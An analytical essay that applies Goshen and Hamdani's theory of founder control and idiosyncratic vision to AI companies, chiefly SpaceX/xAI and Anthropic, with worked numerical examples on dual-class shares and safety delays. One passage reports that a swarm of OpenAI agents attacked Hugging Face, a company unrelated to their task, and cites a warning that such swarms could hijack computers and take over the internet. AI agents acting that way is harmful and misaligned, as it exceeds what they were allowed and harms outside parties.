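# Idiosyncratic vision and founder control: does the theory justify shielding AI founders from shareholders?

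## Votes, cash-flow rights and controlling founders

Under founder control, the people who started a company keep enough votes to decide who runs it, even after outside investors own a large part of it. Mark Zuckerberg has this control at Meta, and Elon Musk has it at SpaceX. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, have a version of it. The usual complaint is that founder control leaves other people's money with someone they cannot fire. The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defended it in their 2016 paper *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*. They argued that a founder may want control to carry out a plan whose worth outsiders cannot verify, and that the law should protect both that control and the other shareholders.

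The theory's examples came from cars, computers and search engines. Anthropic, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, has warned that its technology could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people. It is far from obvious that the theory's defense of founder control covers founders who say such things about their own product. To judge whether it does, we first need to know what shareholders own and how they can lose it.

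### What a share carries

A share gives its holder a claim on the company's money and a vote. The claim, called a cash-flow right, covers whatever remains after the company has paid its suppliers, employees and lenders. Shareholders receive this as dividends, or as a higher share price if the company keeps the money and grows. They use their votes mainly to elect directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, so whoever can elect most of the directors can in the end decide what the company does. Lawyers call this power "control rights".

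In the simplest design, every share has one vote and the same claim on profits. Someone who owns 3% of the company receives 3% of the profits and casts 3% of the votes, so both rights are pro rata, or proportional to the stake. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), an association of large investors, treats "one share, one vote" as a bedrock principle and defended it in a letter to SpaceX.

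At most large American and British companies many people and funds own small stakes and nobody controls the vote. This is dispersed ownership. The managers of such a company keep their jobs only while the shareholders put up with them, since a majority can elect new directors, or an outside bidder can buy most of the shares and do the same. (Doing so is harder than it sounds. Some boards put only a third of their seats up for election each year, and some can flood a hostile bidder with cheap new shares sold to everyone else.)

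Other companies have a controlling shareholder, a person or group with enough votes to decide shareholder matters whatever the others want. Holding more than half the votes is enough for control and also makes a hostile takeover impossible. Where every share has one vote, this control is expensive because the controller has to own about half the company and keep money in it that a cautious investor would spread across many investments.

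Dual-class shares let a founder control a company without paying for half of it. Some shares carry more votes than others but the same claim on profits, and the founder keeps the ones with more votes. Goshen and Hamdani illustrate this with a company of ten shares, each with an equal claim on profits. Investors own nine, which together carry 49% of the votes, and the founder owns the tenth, which carries 51%.

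| | Shares | Votes | Cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 1 | 51% | 10% |
| Investors | 9 | 49% | 90% |

If this company pays out $100, the founder gets $10 and the investors get $90. If every investor votes to replace her, she still wins, 51 to 49. The gap between her share of the votes and her share of the cash flow, known as the wedge, is 41 percentage points. If all ten shares carried equal votes, she would need six to be sure of winning, so with the special share she avoids the cost of five more.

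Companies usually separate votes from cash-flow rights by giving the founder's shares more votes than public investors' shares. At SpaceX, for example, the founder's shares have ten votes each and public investors' shares have one. Meta, Alphabet, Palantir and Berkshire Hathaway also have more than one class of shares, according to Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026). *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that the share of companies listing in the United States with unequal voting rights rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Founder-led technology companies with venture-capital backing account for much of the recent increase.

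Supporters say the extra votes protect a founder from short-term market pressure. The Council of Institutional Investors, quoted by Reuters, replies that a "founder-knows-best approach" can entrench managers and blind them to the need for a new strategy. Both could be true of the same founder at different times, which is partly why the arrangement is hard to judge. A company writes its dual-class structure into its charter before it lists, and afterwards the other shareholders cannot undo it without the controller's consent. Some charters include a sunset clause, which ends the special votes after a set time or event.

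### How the other shareholders can lose

Economists use the term agency costs for the losses that investors suffer when the person running the company manages badly or takes value for themselves. Suppose a woman owns a bakery and hires a manager. If he opens an hour late every morning because the lost sales are not his, he is managing badly, and she loses money without his becoming any richer. If he buys the flour from his brother at twice the going price, he is taking value, because the extra money she spends goes to his family.

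Large companies have both problems. Bad management can mean slack effort, or an acquisition that a chief executive makes mostly to run a bigger company. Taking can mean excessive pay, or a contract with another business the controller owns. Goshen and Hamdani expect the main danger to be bad management under dispersed ownership, where the managers own little of the company, and taking where there is a controlling shareholder. They rate dual-class companies as highly exposed to both. The founder in the ten-share company bears only a tenth of the cost of her mistakes, and nobody can remove her for them.

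Taking can be hard to recognize. In another of their examples, a founder owns 60% of a company that is developing a new product, and she sincerely believes the product needs a component made only by a supplier she wholly owns. To put figures on it, suppose the supplier overcharges by $10. She loses $6 through her stake in the buyer and gains $10 through the supplier, so she comes out $4 ahead, and the other shareholders lose that $4. The founder with one share in ten would come out $9 ahead on the same overcharge. But if there is no overcharge and the component really is the only one that works, shareholders who block the deal out of suspicion hurt themselves as well as her.

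The $4 is a private benefit of control, a gain that goes to the controller and not to the other shareholders. Private benefits also include nonmonetary gains such as fame, political influence and the satisfaction of being in charge, which are harder to police because they don't appear in the accounts. A founder who wants to be remembered for building the first superhuman machine would get a private benefit from building it, whether or not it made a profit. If the plan works and the company pays out its earnings pro rata, the investors in the ten-share company collect 90% of them. Most scholars before Goshen and Hamdani explained the wish for control by private benefits, and much of the argument about founders is over which of these gains they want.

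Courts treat the two kinds of loss differently. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a business decision that directors made in good faith, after a reasonable process and without a conflict of interest, even if it ends in disaster. When the controller stands on both sides of a deal, as the owner of the supplier does, the rule ordinarily does not apply, and a judge can ask whether the terms were fair.

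A minority shareholder at a founder-controlled company has some protection against theft by the founder but very little against her honest mistakes. He cannot outvote her, and courts will not hear a claim that her plan is merely foolish. He can sell his shares, but buyers may also doubt the plan and offer less for them.

### Founder control at the AI companies

Until recently, the debate over founder control was about search engines, social networks and a few newspapers. In 2026, two companies that build frontier AI went public in the two largest stock market listings on record, with their founders holding a majority of the votes on most matters.

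SpaceX, the earlier of the two, is a rocket company that acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq in June. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that American companies file before they list, Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering. Adams and Ferreira put his share of the cash-flow rights at about 42%. Musk has openly linked his wish for control to AI. At Tesla, his car company, every share has one vote, and he complained that he did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted" on the recommendation of the firms that advise shareholders how to vote. One can read the remark as a plea for responsible stewardship or as a good reason to worry, but in both readings he is asking for the protection that dual-class shares give.

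Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. Its shares opened on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 at $111.50, against an offer price of $83, and had slipped to around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust elects a majority of the directors, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains. This arrangement is close to the ten-share example. The main difference is that the founders can defeat the public shareholders in a vote but, because of the trust, cannot fill most of the board themselves, which matters when comparing Anthropic with SpaceX.

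On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in a message that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reproduced. The founders' votes make that promise easier to keep, because shareholders who would prefer faster releases can sell but can't outvote them. The same votes would be just as useful to founders whose vision is to build advanced AI as fast as possible because they believe being first is worth the risk. A rule that shields cautious founders from shareholders will also shield reckless ones, unless someone can distinguish them in terms that a court or an investor could apply.

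Meta is the older case. Zuckerberg took it public as Facebook, with dual-class shares, long before it was spending heavily on AI, so its early investors accepted his control of a social network. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation chooses the company's board and no founder holds a controlling block of votes, so it is not a case of founder control. It is still a useful comparison, because ordinary investors there also lack the final say.

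### Questions for anyone judging a founder's claim

Several groups may have to decide whether a founder deserves this protection. Investors choose whether to buy shares with weak votes, and directors may have to approve a deal that would keep the founder in charge. Judges hear the lawsuits, and lawmakers can restrict dual-class shares or leave them alone. They can all use the same questions, which apply equally to Zuckerberg, Musk and the Anthropic founders.

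1. **What does the founder see that outsiders cannot verify?** Goshen and Hamdani call the value that she sees in such a plan her idiosyncratic vision. If investors already agree with her about what the plan is worth, there is nothing idiosyncratic about it, and she has less need of protection from them.
2. **Is it a vision of a business?** Their definition requires a sincere belief that the plan will earn more than the market does. A belief that AI could cause a catastrophe may be just as sincere, and just as hard to verify, without being a belief about returns at all.
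3. **Did the investors agree to it?** Buying shares with weak votes means accepting the founder's judgment about how to make money. It may or may not mean accepting that she can give up profits for the sake of a mission.
4. **Who pays if she is wrong?** When a shoe store fails, its owners and lenders lose their money. An AI company could also do external harm, which falls on people who neither own the company nor have any contract with it.
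5. **Would the shareholders decide better?** Votes that the founder loses will go to somebody, in practice often to large funds with stakes in hundreds of other companies. Those funds might care more than she does about harm to the rest of the economy, or they might simply want the next product sooner.
6. **What does she stand to lose, and what could she take?** The answer depends on her wedge, on how much of her wealth is in the company, and on what other businesses she owns that might deal with it.
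7. **Has this kind of protection paid, and when should it end?** Investors have decades of experience with dual-class companies, though very little of it with companies that build advanced AI. A founder who deserved control at the listing may not deserve it twenty years later.

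## The argument for protecting a founder's vision

A founder who controls a company through a large stake could sell that stake, invest the money in hundreds of companies and let the new owners hire her as chief executive. Goshen and Hamdani developed their theory to explain why so many founders choose not to do this.

### Two older explanations

The usual earlier explanation for why founders keep control was that controllers want to take from the other shareholders. On this account, a founder accepts the risk of having all her money in one company because control lets her collect more than her share. Evidence for this comes from countries whose laws protect small shareholders badly. Controlling shareholders are more common there, and buyers pay a larger premium over the market price of ordinary shares for a controlling block. This suggests that people buy control in order to take from other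 shareholders, since control is worth most where taking is easiest.

Goshen and Hamdani reply that the United States protects small shareholders well and still has plenty of controlling shareholders. They also point to private-equity funds, which pay a premium for control of a company, reorganize it and sell it a few years later at a profit, without making side deals with it. They interpret the premium differently, arguing that a founder who expects her company to beat the market will demand a high price to give up control, even if she meant to share all the gains with other shareholders.

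That is a fair point about any single sale, but it explains less well why premiums are lower where the law is stronger, since founders in those countries presumably have ambitious plans too. Goshen and Hamdani accept that private benefits motivate some controllers, especially where the law is weak. They claim that a founder who doesn't want to take anything could still want control.

The other explanation is that private benefits are a large shareholder's wages for watching the managers. She watches them more closely than thousands of small shareholders would, but watching is work and holding the block is costly, so investors should let her take a little extra. Gilson and Schwartz, in *Contracting About Private Benefits of Control*, argue along these lines that there is an optimal level of such taking. Goshen and Hamdani answer that investors who value the watching can pay for it openly.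 If a company is worth $100 and the founder is selling half of it, investors who think her vigilance is worth 2% could pay the full $50 for 48% of the shares. In the 1990s, the technology company Therma-Wave paid the investment firm Bain Capital openly in this way, under a written advisory agreement.

### What counts as idiosyncratic vision

"Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision" argues that a founder wants control because she fears investors will stop a plan she believes in. Her idiosyncratic vision is the value she sees in that plan. Outsiders cannot observe or verify that value, so a good presentation won't win them over and she needs votes to protect the plan. If the plan works, investors will share the profits with her pro rata, which gives them some reason to let her have those votes.

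The plan need not involve an invention. Goshen and Hamdani give the example of someone who opens a shoe store on a street that already has ten, because she thinks she can do better. She might have a new way to motivate the staff or finance the stock, or she might just believe that she is the best person to run the store. But pride, fame and political power don't count as part of the vision, because she can't share them with investors.

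A founder who can fund her company entirely by herself can keep losing money for as long as she likes, even if every expert in the field tells her the plan is hopeless. Once she takes other people's money, she needs them to tolerate the losses too.

Goshen and Hamdani's main example is the three car companies Henry Ford founded. Ford had not invented the automobile, owned no valuable rights in the technology, and had hundreds of competitors, but he had firm ideas about how to design and build a car. Investors controlled his first company, the Detroit Automobile Company. They wanted to start selling cars at once, while he wanted to perfect the design, and after a series of delays they shut the company down.

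Investors also controlled the Henry Ford Company, where the same quarrel ended with Ford's removal. His replacement, Henry Leland, changed the company's name to Cadillac and successfully produced the car that Ford had designed. At the Ford Motor Company, his third attempt, Ford insisted on keeping control and built one of the great successes in business history. (Control did not end the quarrels. The Dodge brothers, who owned a minority stake, later sued him over dividends.)

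This shows why Ford wanted control. It is less clear that his investors were wrong to refuse it, because Cadillac did well without him, selling a car he had resisted putting into production. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge Cadillac's success and say they are not using Ford to show that entrepreneurs are always right.

Steve Jobs lost a similar argument at Apple in 1985. He had a strategy for raising sales of the Macintosh Office, a set of products for businesses, but the board sided with the chief executive, John Sculley. Jobs had to leave the Macintosh division and then the company. His successes after he returned in 1997 make the board's decision look foolish, but they came from other products more than a decade later, and nobody knows whether the 1985 plan would have worked. Both stories are also famous because the founder later triumphed. Investors must have stopped many founders whose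 plans were bad, but few people write books about those cases.

### A setback in numbers

Goshen and Hamdani think a founder is in particular danger after a setback. Investors who backed an untested idea may be harder to persuade a second time, when the product is late. The delay could have an innocent cause, such as a technical obstacle or slower market growth than expected. It could also mean the founder is lazy or not up to the job. She might even know the project is doomed and want to keep drawing her salary. Investors can't easily distinguish these cases, because she would ask for more time and money in all of them.

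Suppose the ten-share company described earlier, in which the founder has 51% of the votes and 10% of the cash flow, has missed a deadline for its product. Finishing the product would cost another $100m, which the company still has in the bank. The product will bring in $1,000m if it works and nothing if it fails. The founder puts the chance of success at 30%, and the investors put it at 5%.

| | Chance of success | Expected income | Further cost | Expected result | Decision |
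|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 30% | $300m | $100m | $200m gain | Continue |
| Investors | 5% | $50m | $100m | $50m loss | Stop |

Both sides want the company to make as much money as possible, so each should want to continue only if they put the chance above 10%. If the investors have control, they stop the project and keep the $100m. The founder believes this loses $200m, $180m of which belonged to the investors. If she has control, she continues, and the investors believe this loses $50m, $45m of which belonged to them.

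The outcome may not show who was right. Even the founder estimates a 70% chance of failure, so she can blame bad luck if the project fails. If it succeeds, the investors can say she was lucky.

Her votes protect her here only because the company already has the money. If it had to raise the $100m from the same investors, they could end the project by refusing to invest, however few votes they had. Goshen and Hamdani make this point about investors who pay in stages and can stop before each payment. The point matters for any company that repeatedly needs new money, as frontier AI companies do.

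Investors can also anticipate this problem when they first buy shares. Suppose the founder owns all ten shares and is selling nine of them, and everyone agrees that a setback like this one has a 40% chance of happening. If she keeps control, she will carry on after the setback when the investors would stop, which would lose them $45m. Their expected loss is 40% of that, or $18m, so they offer $18m less for the nine shares. The founder therefore pays for her control through the lower price, which compensates the investors in advance for the risk.

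If she will own only a tenth of the company, she would not think control worth the price. By her own estimate, control adds 40% of $200m, or $80m, to the company's value, but her share of that is $8m, and she has given up $18m to get it. With a 60% stake, she would think it worth the price, because her share of the gain would be $48m and the investors, who would then own 40%, would ask for a discount of only $8m.

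Goshen and Hamdani expect that founders will often value control at more than investors charge for it. With these figures, that is true only for a founder who keeps more than a fifth of the company. One who keeps a tenth and still insists on control must either believe the chance of success is above 55% or want something from control besides money.

### Why the disagreement can last

Goshen and Hamdani give several reasons why a founder can't settle the matter by telling investors everything she knows. Some plans lose their value once competitors hear of them. Sometimes her only evidence is her own conviction, which comes from experience and intuition that she can't put into a spreadsheet. And investors who have seen all the same facts may still disagree with her about what will happen. She would still bid the most for the project in an auction where every bidder could read every document.

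A detailed contract limiting how long the project may run and how much it may lose would not solve the problem either. The two sides can't foresee everything that might happen, and a court may be unable to check whether some of it has happened.

Goshen and Hamdani also do not trust the stock market to correct investors' doubts. They suggest markets may favor quick results, though they admit scholars dispute this. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, made a similar case to shareholders when defending their special voting rights. They wrote that Google took more than three years to ship its first Android phone, and that Android took another three to catch on.

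Although people disagree all the time, this part of the theory was controversial because of a result that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Suppose two rational people start from the same prior, meaning the same beliefs before either has seen any evidence. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be the same. If an investor's estimate is 5% and he learns that an equally rational founder's is 30%, he should suspect that she has seen something encouraging, and raise his estimate. She should likewise suspect that he has seen something discouraging, and lower hers.

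The result depends on a shared prior, which economists' models usually assume, as the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* points out. Economists who accepted that assumption could not explain a lasting dispute over control by a difference of opinion alone. They needed the two sides to have different information or different goals, and private benefits gave a reason for the goals to differ.

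The influential model of control in Aghion and Bolton (1992), *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, changed for exactly this reason. It describes an entrepreneur with no money and a wealthy investor. Their contract cannot cover every future decision, so one of them must have the right to make the rest. In the published version, the investor cares only about money, while the entrepreneur also cares about other rewards.

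Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that he and Philippe Aghion first gave the entrepreneur and the investor different beliefs, with the entrepreneur more optimistic. Colleagues almost unanimously advised them to remove this difference. Economists were already being asked to accept incomplete contracts, and they would not accept differing beliefs in the same paper.

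The abandoned version only partly fits Goshen and Hamdani's theory. In that version, the entrepreneur keeps control while the venture goes well, because that is when she and the investors disagree most, and gives it up when things go badly, as a borrower does on default. In Goshen and Hamdani's theory, the founder most wants control after a setback. The better arrangement depends on how bad news changes each side's beliefs. If a missed deadline makes the founder doubt the plan too, she loses little by handing over control, but if only the investors lose confidence, she loses all she expected to gain from the plan.

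Bolton also notes that a modeler can rewrite a difference of opinion as a particular kind of private benefit. This makes a real founder's motives hard to judge. Suppose another founder, also with a tenth of the company, agrees with the investors that the chance of success is 5%. She expects to lose $5m by continuing, but running the project is worth $10m to her in pleasure and prestige. She will also continue, and she will probably tell investors that she believes in the project.

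Van den Steen (2010), in *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, models people who start from different priors. They value control because each expects to make better decisions than the others would, and control becomes more valuable as the disagreement grows. He concludes that one person should have all the control and all the income from a project, because the person in charge thinks most highly of the decisions and so values the resulting income most. This supports giving founders control, but it doesn't support dual-class shares, which separate votes from income.

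### Tying control to a large stake

Goshen and Hamdani reach a similar view about the size of the founder's stake. They compare three ways of owning a public company, and the table below gives their ratings in plain terms.

| | Losses from bad management | Losses from taking | Founder's freedom to pursue her vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed ownership | Low | Low | Low |
| Control through a large stake, one vote per share | Low | Medium | High |
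| Dual-class shares | High | High | High |

The paper that people cite in defense of founder control rates dual-class companies worst for agency costs, even though a founder with dual-class shares has no more freedom than one who owns most of the company. It favors an arrangement in which the founder controls the company only as long as she owns a large part of it.

A large stake reassures investors because she loses her own money when she makes a mistake, and because she can't sell quickly and walk away. It can also distinguish the founder who believes in her plan from the one who merely enjoys running it. Give each of them 60% of the company in the setback example. The believer now expects to gain $120m by continuing, so she continues. The other founder expects to lose $30m for the sake of $10m worth of enjoyment, so she stops. When each owned a tenth, both carried on and nobody could tell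 them apart. (A large enough appetite for fame would defeat this test too.)

Goshen and Hamdani say a company might use dual-class shares when investors have unusual faith in a particular founder, or when the founder can't afford half of a very large company. They thought such cases were uncommon. In 2016 they cited a count by Robert Daines and Michael Klausner in which only 6% of companies going public had dual-class shares, and they attributed the low figure to investors' fear of agency costs.

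By 2025 the figure had risen to about 35%. Investors may have come to trust founders more. Goshen and Hamdani's own account of bargaining suggests another possible explanation, that founders can demand better terms when investors have a lot of money to put into promising companies. If so, the popularity of dual-class shares is evidence that investors were willing to accept them, at some price, to get into these companies, but not that they think the arrangement is good.

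### What the law should protect

Goshen and Hamdani want courts to leave a controller's business decisions alone unless she has a conflict of interest. The business judgment rule already requires roughly this, and the standard defense is that a controller with a large stake has every incentive to decide well. Goshen and Hamdani offer a new defense, arguing that by buying their shares, investors agreed not to have a say. In their words, "the business judgment was sold to the controller-entrepreneur."

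Under this argument, judges should not intervene in a founder's plan even if every other shareholder thinks it is certain to lower the value of the shares. A court is less able than an investor to assess such a plan because it needs provable facts.

The argument doesn't require founders to be right most of the time. Goshen and Hamdani say they don't need to know which founders have a plan that will beat the market or how often such plans succeed, only that many founders are pursuing one and that some will succeed. This is enough to show that stopping founders would sacrifice some gains, but not that those gains exceed the losses from leaving founders alone. The argument therefore depends mostly on the bargain in which investors gave up their say and the founder, in return, put a large part of her own money at risk.

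Only part of that applies to a dual-class company. Shareholders in SpaceX or Anthropic could read about the founders' voting rights before buying, so a judge can hold them to the terms. But a founder with a small stake has committed less in return for control, and Goshen and Hamdani designed their legal rules for controllers who have committed a lot.

They are also wary of rules that fill boards with independent directors, because a skeptical director can't verify the founder's plan any better than an investor can. They say the controller should at least be able to appoint a majority of the board, which chooses the chief executive. Musk has enough votes to do this at SpaceX, but Anthropic's founders can't because of the trust, so a board they did not choose could replace them.

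Goshen and Hamdani also argue that nobody should be able to take control from the founder without her consent, even for a fair price. Lawyers call this protection by a property rule. Under the alternative, a liability rule, someone may take a thing without consent and a court sets the price they owe. A court could work out the market price of the founder's shares, but that price leaves out the extra value that only she sees in the company. In the setback example, the investors would value the project at nothing, since they would stop it, while she values it at $200m.

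Goshen and Hamdani test this principle on a bank. New rules require the bank to raise capital, which it can do by issuing shares or selling a subsidiary. The controlling shareholder owns 51% and has no cash to buy more. If the bank issues more than two new shares for every hundred that exist, she will own less than half. Suppose issuing shares would be better for the bank. Directors ordinarily have to do what is best for the company, but Goshen and Hamdani say that here the board must sell the subsidiary, because issuing shares would take control away from her.

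Proponents of this view cite two decisions from Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies. In one, *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), the court held that directors had breached their duties by diluting the controller's stake, even though they did it to save the company from insolvency.

This is a lot to ask of the other shareholders. They accept that the founder may make mistakes with their money, and also that the company may turn down a better deal to keep her in charge. The defense is again that they agreed to this at the start. Dual-class shares make the problem less common, because a company can sell shares with few or no votes and leave the founder's control almost untouched. This is very useful to a founder whose company needs to raise money repeatedly. It also lets her stake shrink while her control stays the same, which is how a company moves from the middle row of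 the table to the bottom one.

The bargain binds the founder as well. Other shareholders keep their right to a pro rata share of the profits, and Goshen and Hamdani argue that courts should protect them if the controller tries to change the voting terms after they have paid. Suppose she sold shares with one vote each and later proposes that shares should gain votes the longer someone holds them. Long-standing holders like her would gain voting power relative to new investors, so she could sell part of her stake and keep control. Delaware's courts have declined to examine such plans strictly because they formally treat all shareholders alike. Goshen and Hamdani think this is a mistake, because it frees her from the promise to keep her own money at risk.

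Musk's claim to control is therefore weaker at Tesla than at SpaceX. Investors in SpaceX bought shares knowing that he would control the company, while Tesla sold shares with one vote each. If Musk is worried that Tesla's shareholders will remove him, he can ask them for more control and offer something in return, but Goshen and Hamdani's argument gives him no right to take more control without their consent.

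### Shareholders make mistakes too

Goshen later extended the argument from founders to companies in general. In *Principal Costs*, Goshen and Squire (2017) observe that scholars had spent forty years on the losses that managers cause. Shareholders, the principals in this relationship, also cause losses when they make the decisions. Goshen and Squire call losses from honest mistakes competence costs and losses from disloyalty conflict costs. Either group can cause both, which makes four kinds of loss.

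| | Honest mistake | Disloyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders decide | They stop a good project because they can't tell it from a bad one | A fund votes for a merger because it also owns the other company |
| Managers decide | They continue a bad project because they believe in it | They buy from a supplier they own at too high a price |

Giving one group more control reduces the losses caused by the other but increases the losses it causes itself. The best arrangement for a company is the one that minimizes the total, and Goshen and Squire expect this to vary from company to company. They conclude that lawmakers should let each company choose its own arrangement instead of requiring some features and banning others. According to Fordham Law News' *Richard Squire's Article Named a Top 10 Corporate Law Article of 2017* (2018), they were arguing against mandatory rules that try to reduce agency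 costs by giving shareholders more control. A ban on dual-class shares would be such a rule.

A controlling founder fits awkwardly into this scheme because she is both a manager and the largest voter. *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) traces principal costs back to a 1976 article by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, and finds them even in a company whose sole owner runs it. If she spends the company's money on her own comforts, it is worth less, even though she has cheated no other shareholder. So the idea of principal costs can count against any owner with power over a company, including its founder.

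It also seems hard to add up the total in advance. To know whether the investors' mistakes would cost more than the founder's, we would need to know whose estimate was better, which is what they disagree about. Goshen and Squire can avoid this problem by leaving the choice to the company and its investors, who at least have their own money at stake, but a judge or lawmaker who has to form a view can't avoid it so easily.

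We can still roughly calculate who should decide after the setback. Suppose that either the founder's 30% or the investors' 5% is the true chance of success. Letting the investors decide costs the company $200m if her estimate is right, and letting her decide costs it $50m if theirs is. An outsider who can't judge the product should therefore let her decide if there is more than a one-in-five chance that her estimate is right.

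So it can make sense to defer to founders who are usually wrong, because a success brings in much more than a failure costs. But this is true only because no one can lose more than the $100m in the bank by continuing.

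## Is a belief about catastrophic risk a business vision?

In the setback example, the founder wanted to carry on and her investors wanted to stop. A founder who thinks her AI system could cause a disaster may instead want to hold it back for a few months, even though it is nearly finished and customers are waiting. Investors who think the danger is small see only the lost sales. She needs votes for much the same reason as Henry Ford, who also wanted to perfect his product before selling it, but he expected the wait to make money and she may not.

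### The belief and the plan

A belief about catastrophic risk is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might come. Dario Amodei has published several. In January 2026 he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people acted quickly and wisely, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. By September he was more specific. After a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that one of Anthropic's safety leads put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%.

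Whether these estimates are right doesn't depend on who owns the shares, and people who accept them can make very different plans. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Infobae observed that Amodei's essay repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point. But Amodei stayed, kept building and asked the whole industry to slow down. Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's proposal while running a competitor. Another founder with the same fears might build as fast as possible so that someone more reckless doesn't get there first.

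A belief about catastrophic risk can't be an idiosyncratic vision on its own, because it isn't a plan. A shoe seller may be convinced that winters are getting colder, but the belief becomes part of her business only when she orders boots. The founder's belief meets one of Goshen and Hamdani's two requirements, because outsiders can't verify it. The other is that the founder expects a return to share with investors, and that depends on how she plans to act on the belief.

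### Three reasons to be careful

One reason to build safe AI is that customers will pay for it. A bank doesn't want an assistant that leaks its files, and a founder may think banks care about this more than investors realize. Anthropic makes this argument as part of its case for itself. Amodei says the company set out to show that it could build carefully and succeed commercially, and to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". If businesses do want safe models, all the shareholders profit. This plan fits the definition as well as the shoe store does.

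Anthropic also hopes its competitors will copy it, which it calls a "race to the top". Amodei has described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. He says those companies then take more interest in the practices. The public gains when competitors copy a good practice, but Anthropic loses any advantage the practice gave it in attracting staff or customers. A founder who welcomes this is no longer thinking only about returns.

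A second reason is to protect the company's value. A disaster could lead to lawsuits and bans and drive customers away. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have the company's most valuable asset. Money saved is worth as much to shareholders as money earned, so this plan also fits the theory. Goshen and Hamdani add in a footnote that their account would still hold for a plan that earns only a normal market return, if that return covers all the money, time and effort invested. So a precaution that just pays for itself isn't ruled out.

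The third reason is to protect outsiders at the shareholders' expense. The founder expects the precaution to reduce the company's earnings even if she is right about the danger. She may be sincere, and nobody may be able to check her estimate, but there is no extra return to share.

Goshen and Hamdani exclude this plan in two footnotes. In one, they exclude fame, satisfaction and other rewards that only the founder enjoys. In the other, they assume that founders and investors value control only for its effect on the return on their investment. They were probably not thinking of a founder who wants to save strangers, but the footnotes still cover her, because the strangers' safety isn't a return on anyone's shares and only she would enjoy the satisfaction of having protected them.

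Goshen and Hamdani assume that the founder and investors both want to maximize the company's expected return and disagree only about how. The sensible test for a particular decision is therefore whether the founder thinks the company would be worth less without it. She could object that Goshen and Hamdani define a vision as a whole business strategy, not as each decision within it. If she expects the company to beat the market by $20bn even after spending $1bn on the safety of strangers, her strategy still seems to qualify. But by the same reasoning, she could spend the $1bn on a newspaper that gives her good coverage.

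The same test applies to Mark Zuckerberg and Musk. If Zuckerberg held back a Meta model because he feared that a scandal would drive away advertisers, he would be protecting the company's value, but he would be sacrificing some of that value if he did it for the public's sake and expected Meta to be poorer as a result. Musk's worry about building a robot army at Tesla and then being ousted is about who should command the robots. It would become a business vision if he also thought Tesla would earn more with him in charge, which he may well think.

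### A delay in numbers

Suppose a company has a new model ready. Holding it back for further safety work would cost $2bn in lost profits. The founder believes the work would cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 2%. If a disaster would cost the company $30bn, the delay would save shareholders 8% of $30bn, or $2.4bn, on average. That is $400m more than the delay would cost, so by her estimate it is a good investment.

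Her investors think the work would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. By their estimate, the delay saves $300m and costs $2bn. This is the same kind of disagreement as in the setback example. If the theory justifies protecting the founder who wants to finish her product, it also justifies protecting this one.

Now suppose the founder's estimate of the risk is the same, but the company is worth only $10bn and a disaster would do $100bn of harm in total. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but nobody can make them pay for the remaining $90bn.

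| Who is estimating | Company's loss in a disaster | Fall in the risk | Saved for shareholders | Cost of delay | Result for shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | $30bn | 8 points | $2.4bn | $2bn | $0.4bn gain |
| Investors | $30bn | 1 point | $0.3bn | $2bn | $1.7bn loss |
| Founder | $10bn | 8 points | $0.8bn | $2bn | $1.2bn loss |

In the last row, the delay costs $2bn and prevents $8bn of expected harm, a large net gain for society. But $7.2bn of the benefit goes to outsiders, so by the founder's own estimate the shareholders end up $1.2bn worse off. They can accept her estimate and still object to the sacrifice she is asking them to make.

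With these odds, the delay pays for itself if the company has at least $25bn to lose. The same precaution, based on the same beliefs, could therefore be a sacrifice when a founder's company is worth $10bn and a business vision once it has grown to $30bn.

The largest AI companies are far above that figure. Before its listing, Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2tn, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Infobae. At that value, a delay that cost $2bn would pay for itself if it cut the chance of losing the whole company by a tenth of a percentage point. The founders of a company that size can defend a lot of caution on financial grounds alone.

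They can't defend all of it this way. Most disasters would not wipe out the company, and one that nobody could trace to the company might cost it very little. The delay could also cost much more than $2bn if a competitor used the time to take the lead.

### The case for protecting the sacrifice

If a founder deserves protection when she delays a product to save her company, she may also deserve it when she delays one to prevent a catastrophe. She has the same trouble justifying either delay to her investors. In the second case, her evidence may be a feeling, from years of work with AI systems, that a model is behaving strangely. She may be unable to publish the details because they would help an attacker. She also could not have written a contract in advance that listed every danger worth a delay. Goshen and Hamdani give much the same reasons for protecting an ordinary founder.

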